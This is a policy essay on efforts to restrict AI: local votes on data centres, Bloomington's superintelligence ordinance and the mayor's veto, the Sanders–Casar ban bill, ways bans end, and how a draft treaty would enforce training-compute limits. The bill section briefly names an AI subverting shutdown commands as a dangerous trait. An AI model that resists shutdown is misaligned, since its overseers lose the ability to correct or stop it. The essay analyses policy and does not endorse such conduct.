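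On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured limits on data centres in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*).

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Passed a full ban | 5 |
| Passed a partial ban, for example on large data centres only | 12 |
| Passed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Required voters' approval for some projects | 2 |
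| Introduced zoning rules | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees from developers | 1 |
| Passed an advisory statement against data centres | 2 |
| Refused to rezone land or allow data centres on it | 5 |
| Rejected the terms of a village's talks with a developer | 1 |
| Rejected an advisory statement in favour of data centres | 7 |
| Rejected stricter reviews of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

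Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, so officials may ignore them. Twenty banned some kind of data centre, three of them for only six months. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) exaggerates in reporting that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Mahoney's figure that 77% of voters rejected data centres combines binding bans with statements of opinion. Other trackers' counts differ slightly. Fortune counted 45, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026).

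The vote in Harwood, a town of about 940 people, was less of an endorsement of data centres than the headlines suggested. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that residents voted 325 to 105 against requiring reviews of large developments. Each review would have involved outside experts, a public hearing and written findings, which the mayor said would cost too much for a city of that size. The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre that the council had already made way for. Supporters of the measure blamed much of its defeat on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

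The industry then won twice in Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters on 1 December allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The two measures covered only the financing, not permission to build, as McCauley (2026) had pointed out in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. The Clarksville votes bring the year's total to 49 measures, of which 46 went against data centres.

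Two more votes are due this month. On 8 December, Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium. A week later, Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more. The limit would apply to the combined demand of several data centres, so a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting a large one into smaller ones.

### A vote against a data centre

Most of the evidence about motives counts against reading these results as support for refusing general AI. Activists complained about energy costs, pollution, water, noise and the loss of farmland, according to the Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026). Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door.

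The text of the measures also fits these motives. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. None of these limits concerns what the computers do. A site that exceeded them would need approval whether it streamed films or trained a model to design proteins. A company could still run a general model for the whole city from another state.

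This also meant that voters gave up little by supporting a ban. Residents of Monterey Park can still use ChatGPT exactly as before. A person who likes AI can reasonably oppose living beside a data centre, just as a frequent flyer can oppose a nearby runway.

Worry about AI itself may still have contributed. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the poll asked about both in one question, so it is unclear how many of these voters were thinking about superintelligence and how many about their electricity bills. The votes are better evidence that people want a say before companies change the place where they live. Mike Swartz, who campaigned for the Harwood measure, said the speed of the existing project had "blindsided" residents. Campaigners for a veto make much the same complaint about AI, but they still have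 to persuade Harwood residents that the two issues are connected.

### Whether refusals reduce computing or move it

A town that refuses a data centre doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of computing in the world. Suppose developers want to build ten large sites, and 40 towns each have enough land and power for one. The developers can still build all ten unless more than 30 towns refuse. Fewer refusals still raise costs and cause delays, since the remaining sites may have worse power connections and their owners can ask for more money.

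Nobody knows how close the United States is to that point. A survey published by UMass Amherst found that only 11% of Americans would support an AI data centre in their community, but most communities haven't held a vote, and some, like Clarksville, will accept one. Training is also easier to move than most industries, because the computers needn't be near the customers. Local refusals have more effect on a project that has already secured its land and power, as in Monterey Park, because the developer loses months or years of work.

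A statewide ban would rule out many sites at once. At roughly a kilowatt each, the 100,000 or more chips that trained Astra would draw about 100 megawatts before cooling, four times the limit Conserve Ohio proposes. But Ohio's neighbours could take the projects, much as Austria's neighbours kept running reactors. Companies could also keep training models in Ohio's existing data centres unless the ban applied to those too.

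If voters in enough places refused data centres, they could still slow general-purpose AI down, whatever their reasons. This would be an odd veto, because nobody would have asked them whether they wanted to restrict the technology. Opponents of general-purpose AI may welcome the delay, but it could end as soon as developers found a way to pay the neighbours' electricity bills.

### No vote yet on general AI

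No measure to ban general AI or superintelligence appears to have reached a ballot in any state or country. The closest attempt was probably a California initiative that Alexander Oldham filed in December 2025. It would have created an AI Safety Commission of seven appointed members. Large AI companies would have had to give the commission a safety plan and notify it before expanding what their systems could do. The commission could have limited the expansion if the plan was inadequate.

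This was a licensing scheme that strict commissioners might have used like a veto. But voters would have approved only the commission and left every later decision to its members. Officials cleared the initiative for signatures in early February 2026, and Oldham withdrew it within about three weeks.

The United States has no national referendum, so a nationwide ban would have to come from Congress. Some progressive Democrats were already pushing for a ban on superintelligence in September (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Switzerland could hold a national vote on general AI, but none of the leading AI companies is based there.

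California looks like the most important place to try, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there and citizens can write the law themselves. But a California ban on training general-purpose AI would not have stopped Astra, which OpenAI trained in Texas. A ban on selling it to Californians would put more pressure on the companies, but Congress could override the ban with federal law, and voters would have to give up a product that many of them use every day.

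## Writing the ban into law and saying what would end it

Elected representatives can ban a technology without putting the question to voters. In 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed a ban on superintelligence, and two members of Congress proposed a national one. These texts had to define the forbidden system, specify what nobody may do with it and set out how the ban would end, whereas a campaign can leave its terms vague.

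### Bloomington's ordinance

In June 2026 Bloomington's council voted 9–0 for a resolution by one of its members, Dave Rollo. The resolution, *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (City of Bloomington, 2026), called for a moratorium on developing AGI until the technology was guaranteed to align with human values and well-being. A resolution only expresses the council's opinion, so no company had to obey it.

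Rollo then sponsored Ordinance 2026-29, which would have the force of law but covers much less. It prohibits distributing or deploying superintelligence within the city. It doesn't apply to AGI, and a laboratory could apparently build a superintelligence in Bloomington as long as it didn't distribute or deploy the system.

Rollo describes the banned technology as an autonomous system that can outperform humans across virtually all cognitive fields and improve its own underlying technology without continuous human supervision (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (Sandweiss, 2026) gives the standard as "vastly outperforming any human". The ban covers only systems that meet every part of Rollo's definition, so today's chatbots would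 stay legal. But a company could try to avoid the ban by having an engineer approve each change its model made to itself, then arguing that people were supervising the process.

*Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (Smith, 2026) reports that Bloomington's ban covers access through browsers and apps. Without that clause the ban would achieve very little, since a resident could use a superintelligence running in Texas, but the clause also means the city would be regulating what people do on their own phones. Before the final vote, the council adopted several amendments, partly to narrow the ordinance and partly to address the worry that it could affect ordinary users of AI.

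Sputnik's *美国布卢明顿市政府禁止使用人工智能* (2026) gives more detail on penalties and repeal, but Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and its account of the ordinance is unreliable. It wrongly reported that the city had banned every use of AI and that the ordinance would become law if the mayor did nothing. It puts the fine at $2,500 for each day of violation, or $912,500 for a year. That would ruin most residents but hardly affect a company that can spend billions on one data centre. The council could not have set the fine much higher, since Indiana law caps a city's fine for a first violation of most ordinances at $2,500. The city could also refer a case to the county prosecutor.

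As proposed, the ordinance required the consent of 95% of registered voters for repeal. Turnout in American elections almost never reaches that level, so a repeal would fail even if everyone who voted supported it.

Sputnik reports a further condition, a scientific consensus that AI is 99.9999% safe. That allows one failure in a million, but how strict the standard is depends on what counts as a failure and how often one could occur. If each conversation is counted, a model that held a billion a day could fail 1,000 times daily and still qualify. If the figure means a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in a year, nobody knows how to demonstrate that for any advanced system.

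The ordinance would also end once the state legislated. WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) describes it as a temporary measure to make up for the absence of state and federal law on advanced AI. This makes sense for a city that hopes to prompt others to act, but depending on what counts as legislating, a state law that only required companies to publish a safety plan might end the ban. State legislators could lift it fairly easily, perhaps without meaning to, even though Bloomington's residents would have almost no chance of lifting it themselves.

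### The mayor's veto

The council passed the ordinance 7–0 on 4 November, with two members absent. On 19 November Mayor Kerry Thomson announced that she would not sign it. In Indiana a mayor has ten days to approve or veto an ordinance, and doing neither counts as a veto.

WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026) gives the mayor's reasons. She thought the risks of increasingly autonomous AI deserved serious consideration, but worried that the ordinance would discourage researchers and entrepreneurs from investing in the city. She also said it was unclear how officials would identify violations, what authority they had to regulate them and what enforcement would require. She found the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling" because the city had recently strengthened its protections against government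 surveillance.

Rollo had tried to answer the economic objection the night before, telling the council that superintelligence was "emphatically not what tech businesses are using here or at IU [Indiana University]". He was probably right. A ban on a system nobody has built takes nothing from a local company, though an investor may still dislike a city that passes such laws. His answer to her point about enforcement was weaker, because a city can't tell which model a resident is using in a browser unless somebody looks or the company reports it.

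The council could override the veto with six of its nine votes. The ordinance had seven supporters, so it could lose one and still pass, even if both absent members voted no. The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council falls short of overriding Thomson veto of seasonal Kirkwood closure* explains that Indiana requires the council to hold an override vote at its first meeting after the mayor's ten days. The meeting on 2 December was therefore the only chance. By 5 December no news outlet appeared to have reported an override. Without an override, the council would have to pass a new ordinance, and Rollo had already said he hoped to work with the mayor on a version she might sign.

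### The federal bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, on 3 September 2026, the day that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His partner in the House of Representatives is Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas. The bill has these main provisions:

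- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence. This ban is permanent.
- The ban also covers systems with certain dangerous abilities. The bill lists six of these precursor traits, and the sponsors give subverting shutdown commands as an example.
- Companies must pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models.
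- The regulator will be an agency of cabinet rank.

Unlike Bloomington's ordinance, the bill applies to development, so it would cover a system that a company built and kept for itself. It would also apply to the companies that train the leading models, wherever in the country they do it.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence much more broadly than Bloomington does. Their definition covers an AI system whose mental abilities "match or exceed" those of people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. Most definitions, including the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, require AI to far exceed people at nearly everything. A system that only matches people across a broad range of tasks is closer to AGI, so the bill may ban a good deal of general AI despite its title.

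The sponsors' descriptions differ on this point. A release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". If the bill became law, companies would have to follow its wording, but the difference suggests the sponsors had not settled how much they wanted to ban.

A separate definition covers AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This is closer to what most supporters fear, but a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that an AI had this ability before it was used. "Undermining" is also vague, so a court would have to decide whether a model that could run a very effective propaganda campaign met the definition.

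### Whether it would outlaw today's models

The bill would outlaw systems people already use, according to critics including the libertarian magazine Reason and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund. Their reading is plausible because the definition doesn't specify which humans a system must match, how many tasks make a "broad range" or who does the measuring. If the standard is an average adult, a model that writes, translates, programs and solves mathematical problems matches people at many tasks. Because the bill forbids deployment as well as development, OpenAI might have to switch off Astra.

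The ten-area test by Hendrycks and colleagues shows how uncertain the result of a prosecution would be. GPT-5 scored at or near full marks in three areas but zero for storing long-term memories. A prosecutor could argue that the model matched an educated adult across a broad range of tasks, while OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a model that can't remember past conversations doesn't perform like an educated adult.

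The bill's defenders could reasonably answer that if the permanent ban already covered Astra, it would also cover nearly every more advanced general model, leaving little for the temporary pause to cover. Courts usually avoid reading one part of a law in a way that makes another part pointless, so a judge might conclude that Congress meant the permanent ban to begin somewhere above today's models. But a company with a billion users would not want to rely on that argument. A law that threatens penalties should also give people fair warning of what it forbids, and American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to do so.

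The broad wording has some advantages. Earlier tests of generality would let a developer escape the ban by leaving out one ability, such as hearing. The phrase about easy modification would cover a model missing a part that a customer could easily add. And a legislature that waited for AI to far exceed people at everything might act too late.

The sponsors argue mainly from the companies' own warnings. They say that the leaders of the major AI companies have acknowledged the danger but taken no meaningful steps to address it, and are racing to develop more advanced systems without proper precautions. On this view, the bill would make the companies act on their own warnings. The charge of inaction is too strong, since OpenAI paused some of its training in August and accepted extra computing costs for safeguards. But OpenAI chose those measures itself, and the sponsors can fairly say that it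 could drop them.

Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by rewriting the definition to name the standard of comparison, such as a well-educated adult or an expert in each field, and to specify how many fields a system must cover. It could also exempt models on sale before a certain date. That would protect existing users, though it would favour companies that had released models by then.

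The bill has little prospect of passing soon. Before it was introduced, the law firm Pinsent Masons thought it unlikely to make progress, because it conflicted with the Trump administration's support for AI development and Republicans controlled Congress. Shortly before the November elections, Forkast reported that the bill had no cosponsors. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again.

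### Banning data centres instead

Sanders had already introduced S. 4214, a bill for a moratorium on data centres. Such a law doesn't need to define intelligence, since an inspector can see whether a company is building a data centre. A judge could also tell much more easily when somebody had broken it.

A moratorium on building data centres is a clear rule, but it fits the danger poorly. Companies could still train new general models in the data centres they already have, and those models would keep improving as developers learned to do more with the same chips. The moratorium would also block some computing that nobody meant to refuse, such as a new centre for weather forecasting. It would work better for slowing the whole industry than for banning one kind of AI.

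The two bills could support each other. If Congress wasn't sure it could recognise superintelligence in time, limiting the supply of computing would give a regulator longer to learn how. But a member who voted for S. 4214 because data centres raise electricity prices might not want to ban anything that runs inside them.

### Conditions for lifting a ban

Sanders's bill contains both a permanent ban, with no condition for lifting it, and a pause that has one. Other proposals make lifting the restrictions depend on a date, scientific agreement, public support or a new vote. Bloomington's ordinance relies partly on action by a higher government. The table shows who would decide whether each condition had been met and what could go wrong.

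| Condition | Who decides it has been met | How the ban could end too early | How it could last indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Nobody has to | The danger outlasts the ban | Legislators keep extending it |
| A regulator's finding | The head or members of the agency | A friendly appointee approves weak rules | The agency lacks money or members |
| Scientific consensus | Nobody, unless the law names a panel | The government picks a sympathetic panel | A few dissenters hold out |
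| "Strong public buy-in" | Nobody, unless the law sets a test | A sponsor words the question favourably | Opponents can always cite another poll |
| A new vote | The legislature or the voters | A rich campaign wins a narrow majority | Nobody schedules the vote |
| Action by a higher government | A court, if anyone disputes it | A very weak law counts as action | The higher government does nothing |

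A fixed end date is the simplest condition for lifting a ban, and it has worked. Switzerland's ten-year halt to new nuclear reactors ended on time, while its parliament has kept extending a five-year ban on genetically modified crops. In both cases, elected representatives or voters could reconsider the ban when it was due to end. For AI, the length is hard to choose. Two years may be too short to solve any serious safety problem, while a twenty-year limit would still be in force long after the technology it described was obsolete.

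Under S. 5493 the pause would end when the new agency had working rules, which depends heavily on who runs the agency. The president nominates the heads of cabinet agencies and the Senate confirms them. A president who favoured rapid development could nominate someone who would adopt minimal rules within weeks. A hostile Senate could refuse to confirm anybody, or Congress could withhold funding, as it does to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos. An agency can also exist without being able to act. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, went more than five years, starting in January 2017, without enough members to decide cases.

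A ban can last a long time when ending it depends on a finding that sounds technical. California's 1976 law bans new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a way to dispose of the waste, which it has never done. Many of the law's supporters are content with that, but Californians who only wanted the waste problem solved have ended up with a stricter law than they asked for.

If lifting the ban requires scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe, scientists need a way to establish that without building it. Dean Ball asked supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence how anyone could do this, the Marketing AI Institute reports. Researchers could study smaller systems or try to prove mathematically that a design would stay under control. That might convince some scientists, but others would want evidence from an actual superintelligence, which they couldn't get under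 the ban. Aircraft engineers face a milder version of this problem because they can test a prototype with two pilots aboard before carrying passengers.

Legislators who want to use this condition should name the scientists and set a threshold. Suppose the law creates a panel of 30 and requires 90% to agree that a proposed system is safe. Then 27 members must agree, so four dissenters are enough to keep the ban. With a two-thirds threshold, it would take 11 dissenters. The threshold matters a great deal, but who appoints the panel may matter even more, since researchers' views on these risks are often well known before they join.

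Some proposals leave open the condition for ending the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while keeping today's safe applications available. Read literally, "without" would make the halt permanent, since no powerful technology is free of such risks. The signatories would presumably settle for a low risk, but they would have to agree on how low, and a government ahead in AI would probably accept more risk than one that was behind.

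Public buy-in is the easiest condition to manipulate if the law doesn't specify how to measure it. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, most voters preferred a ban to no regulation, but most preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban. An official could therefore poll the ban against standards to justify lifting it, or against no regulation to justify keeping it. A referendum with its wording and required majority fixed by law would be harder to manipulate, although the campaign could still mislead people.

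A ban lasts longer if several conditions must all be met before it ends. If safety approval and public support each had an independent 50% chance of coming within ten years, there would be only a 25% chance of getting both in that time. The Statement requires both scientific and public agreement, so its supporters should expect a long prohibition even if they think each condition is reasonable.

A legislature could combine several of these tools without making the ban impossible to lift. It might set an end date five years away, require an independent panel to publish its findings a year before that date, and then vote on whether to renew. The panel would inform the decision but couldn't block it. The main choice is whether the ban lapses or continues if the legislature fails to act. Delay would benefit companies if the ban lapses by default, and the ban's supporters if it continues. Someone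 who thinks the danger is extinction will want it to continue, while a patient waiting for a treatment has good reason to prefer that it lapse.

### Why later legislators can usually repeal it

The word "permanent" in an ordinary law only means that the law has no end date. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the US Supreme Court accepted the principle that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature". This principle protects democracy, because a majority that could make its laws unrepealable could keep governing after losing an election.

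Bloomington's 95% requirement conflicts with this rule. A later council could almost certainly repeal the ordinance by an ordinary majority, either all at once or by deleting the requirement first. The requirement might embarrass councillors who ignored it, but it would protect residents less than they might think.

A parliament can easily get around an obstacle it has set for itself, as Britain's did in 2019. A 2011 law required two thirds of all MPs to agree before the country could hold an early election. The government failed to win that majority, so the next day it introduced a short bill that set an election date. The bill needed only an ordinary majority and became law within the week.

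A society can make a ban more durable by making it harder for legislators to undo on their own. Austria moved its nuclear ban into the constitution. In California, legislators can't change a law that voters passed by initiative unless the initiative allows it or the voters agree. A treaty can require a year's notice before a country leaves. These methods also make a badly drafted definition harder to correct.

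In the United States, even an ordinary federal law is fairly hard to repeal. The House and the Senate must both agree, the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate, and the president can veto the repeal. The same obstacles make S. 5493 very unlikely to pass, but they would protect it if it did. Opponents might find it easier to leave the ban in place and withhold money from the agency.

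Campaigners have a serious argument for giving a ban extra protection against repeal. A later Congress could restore a repealed ban, but that might not help if a company had built an uncontrollable system in the meantime. Opponents can reply that patients' deaths during a ban are irreversible too. The fairest compromise may be to delay any repeal until after the next election. Sweden has a similar rule for changing its constitution, which requires two parliamentary votes with a general election between them, so voters can remove politicians who supported the change. A later parliament could also cancel the delay, but it would have to do so in public.

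### How a higher government can override a ban

Cities have the least secure powers. Indiana lets its cities govern their local affairs, but it can remove subjects from their control. In 2016 the legislature stopped Bloomington from banning plastic bags. *State Legislative Preemption in Indiana* (2018) cites this case and argues that state laws like this one hamper local experiments. Bloom Magazine's *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do* says the city also can't control minimum wages or some affordable housing policies.

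The magazine also describes how legislators added a late section to the state budget to cancel Bloomington's plan to annex neighbouring land. The city sued, and in 2020 Indiana's Supreme Court struck the section down because it singled out one city. Indiana therefore might not be able to cancel Bloomington's AI ban alone, but it could forbid every city in the state from passing one.

States face a similar threat from Congress. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can pre-empt state laws explicitly in a statute, and courts can also find that a state law conflicts with a federal one or enters a field that Congress meant to regulate alone. In 2025 the House approved a bill that would have stopped states and cities from regulating AI for ten years. In *Proposed 10-year ban on state AI laws would repeat social media mistakes* (Anzalone, 2025), the legal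 scholar Mark Bartholomew opposed the provision, arguing that social media had shown the danger of hesitating to regulate. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

That December, Donald Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the department would have to persuade judges that a particular law was already invalid. In November 2026 Bloomington's council was still defending its ordinance as a response to the lack of federal law on advanced AI. If Congress passed a weak national standard and barred states from going further, a city or state ban would lose its legal force, no matter how many people had voted for it.

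Pre-emption can be legitimate, though industry sometimes uses it as a trick. A company would struggle to follow 50 definitions of general AI, and a ban in one state affects people elsewhere who had no vote on it. A national legislature represents more of the people affected. The case for pre-emption is strongest when Congress has seriously considered the question itself, and much weaker when it forbids states to act and then does nothing.

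Companies could also challenge a local ban without any help from Congress, by arguing that it burdens trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California forbid the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised almost all of those pigs. Under that ruling, a ban on selling general AI would have a fair chance of surviving if it treated Californian and outside companies alike, but a city would be less likely to succeed if it tried to punish conduct taking place wholly in another state.

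Free speech is a less predictable ground. After a teenager's suicide in Florida, Character.AI claimed that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot had written. A federal court rejected the claim, and the parties later settled, according to the National Constitution Center's *Minnesota considers banning free speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*. The settlement ended the case before an appeal court could set a wider precedent. A ban on access might face a stronger claim, because adults could argue that it violated their own right to receive information.

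Developers might demand compensation for models that a ban had made worthless. *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) favours the government. In that case, the US Supreme Court held that Kansas owed nothing to the owner of a brewery that lost most of its value when the state prohibited alcohol. A legislature could still pay companies something, if only to weaken their opposition.

A ban on data centres is legally safer for a town than a ban on software, because American towns have long controlled land use. The local measures voters passed in November have this advantage, though they don't ban any kind of AI.

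The EU's AI Act sets common rules for the whole market, and a member state generally can't ban AI that complies with them unless the Act allows it. A member state that wanted to ban general-purpose AI would probably have to persuade the others to change the law. The EU has allowed national bans before. In 2015 it let member states ban the growing of genetically modified crops that it had approved, and more than half of them did so.

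## Enforcing the ban at home and abroad

A ban can be legally valid and still achieve nothing if nobody finds out who is breaking it. Bloomington's mayor worried that officials would have to monitor private digital activity to detect violations. A national government is better placed to detect them than a city, because training a leading model takes chips, buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. But much of this advantage disappears if the law forbids any work towards general AI, even with pen and paper.

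### What officials can see

Chips are the easiest thing to track. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that governments could therefore trace most existing chips through sales records and track new ones from the factory.

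How easily officials could find a hidden cluster depends on its size. The table gives the MIRI team's estimates, which use Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit of computing power. The second column shows how long a cluster would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the team's draft treaty would let anyone use to train a model.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When officials would have found it | Some useful methods |
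|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, interviews with staff |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, sting operations, payments to owners who come forward |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sting operations, payments, watching the black market |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

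Governments already know where most of the largest clusters are. Officials would find smaller clusters at about the time those clusters could finish a forbidden training run. That leaves very little room for delay, and the estimates come from people who want the treaty to look feasible.

Independent evidence supports the top of the table. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and the company's own disclosures, and did not require access to the site. At the other end of the table, 16 H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, and would fit in one rack.

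Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are being used for, or who is using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers.

Officials can also watch money, hiring and publications. A company that wants to train a leading model has to raise billions of dollars and recruit hundreds of engineers, and both are hard to do without leaving documents, job advertisements or former employees who talk. A halt in publication can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

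Officials can't see why people do their work. A job advertisement for an expert in training methods looks the same whether the employer wants a better protein model or a general one. Officials can't see ideas either, and a researcher can test a new method on a few chips at home. The gene-edited births of 2018 came to light only because the scientist sought publicity, and much bigger programmes have stayed hidden when they needed no unusual equipment. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments did not grasp the programme's scale until a scientist defected in 1989.

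### Banning a goal or banning a training run

Officials can enforce a limit on training by calculating how much computation a training run used from the chips, the hours and the power, and a court can check the calculation. But a ban on pursuing general AI also requires them to establish what someone was trying to achieve.

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train models on half the usual data. She tests it on weather records, using eight chips, and publishes the method. It would also make language models cheaper to train. Investigators could not tell from measuring her equipment whether she intended that, so they would have to read her messages and question her colleagues.

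The MIRI draft mostly avoids the problem of proving intent by using a legal presumption. Any unauthorised training run above the limit "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

But its authors don't think a limit on training is enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing. They would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

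- much better or much cheaper ways to train general-purpose models
- ways to spread training across many sites, or to evade the limit on computing
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Governments could not fund, publish or teach anything an international body classed as prohibited. To check on each other, they would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The draft argues that this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the draft acknowledges that a project on a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

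Proponents of making AI research secret rely mainly on the precedent of a rule in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is constitutional, since the government dropped its best-known case, against the magazine *The Progressive*, in 1979. A similar rule for AI would cover a far larger field, in which researchers have published openly for decades.

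### The draft agreement

MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. Its researchers published their draft in November 2025, with a commentary on each article. They describe the draft's numbers as guesses.

The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In practice it would also stop the development of more advanced general AI, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. These are the limits:

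| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, unless officials grant an exception |
| Further training of a model that existed before the treaty | Forbidden above 10²³ FLOP |

The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could lawfully train a replacement. People could keep using ChatGPT, but OpenAI couldn't train a successor to it.

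A developer that wanted to do a run in the monitored band would first send the treaty's technical body its code, its data and an estimate of how much computing the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and both would have to agree in writing. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and could order a pause if the model did something worrying.

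To stop people from training in secret, the draft requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be at a declared site. Large data centres would stay where they are, and small clusters would mostly move into them, though their owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Countries would have 120 days to register these clusters, which is optimistic because the authors expect finding the smallest ones to take about two years.

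Inspectors at the sites would have to tell training apart from ordinary use. With today's methods, chips exchange far more data during training than when they answer users' questions, so slow cables between them would prevent training but still allow ordinary use. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, install cameras, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Eventually the chips might report what they are doing, but by one estimate a version secure enough to resist governments is two to five years away.

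The limit of 16 chips is easy to check. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job uses about half of that. Sixteen chips therefore do

16 × (5 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, about two weeks, and 10²⁴ in 125 million seconds, about four years. The paper's figures are 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast. On either assumption, a hobbyist with a legal cluster could enter the monitored band without telling anybody, but would need years to break the main limit. A group that secretly linked ten such clusters could break it in about five months with 16-bit arithmetic, which is why the draft also restricts research on training across many sites.

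Scher and colleagues list the costs of their plan themselves. It would

- give up beneficial abilities that AI would otherwise gain
- create some openings for authoritarian government
- give away America's technological lead
- risk leaking secrets to inspectors
- hurt the industry and financial markets

They think the risk from superintelligence outweighs all of this, and they acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

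### How better algorithms and chips erode the limit

The models that people can train within a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP improve over time, because reaching a given level of ability takes less computing each year. The draft assumes that the computing needed falls to a third each year, but more recent estimates put the fall at a much faster rate. In February 2026, Anson Ho estimated in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that it falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He added that his answer might change from day to day. MIRI itself has published an estimate of roughly sixtyfold, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

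The limit above which runs are forbidden is 100 times the limit above which they are monitored. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a run that needs no permission will match today's largest legal run after 2 ÷ log₁₀ *r* years.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until a run of 10²² FLOP matches one of 10²⁴ today |
|---|---|
| 2× (bottom of Ho's range) | 6.6 years |
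| 3× (the draft's assumption) | 4.2 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 2 years |
| 50× (top of Ho's range) | 1.2 years |
| 60× (MIRI's later estimate) | 1.1 years |

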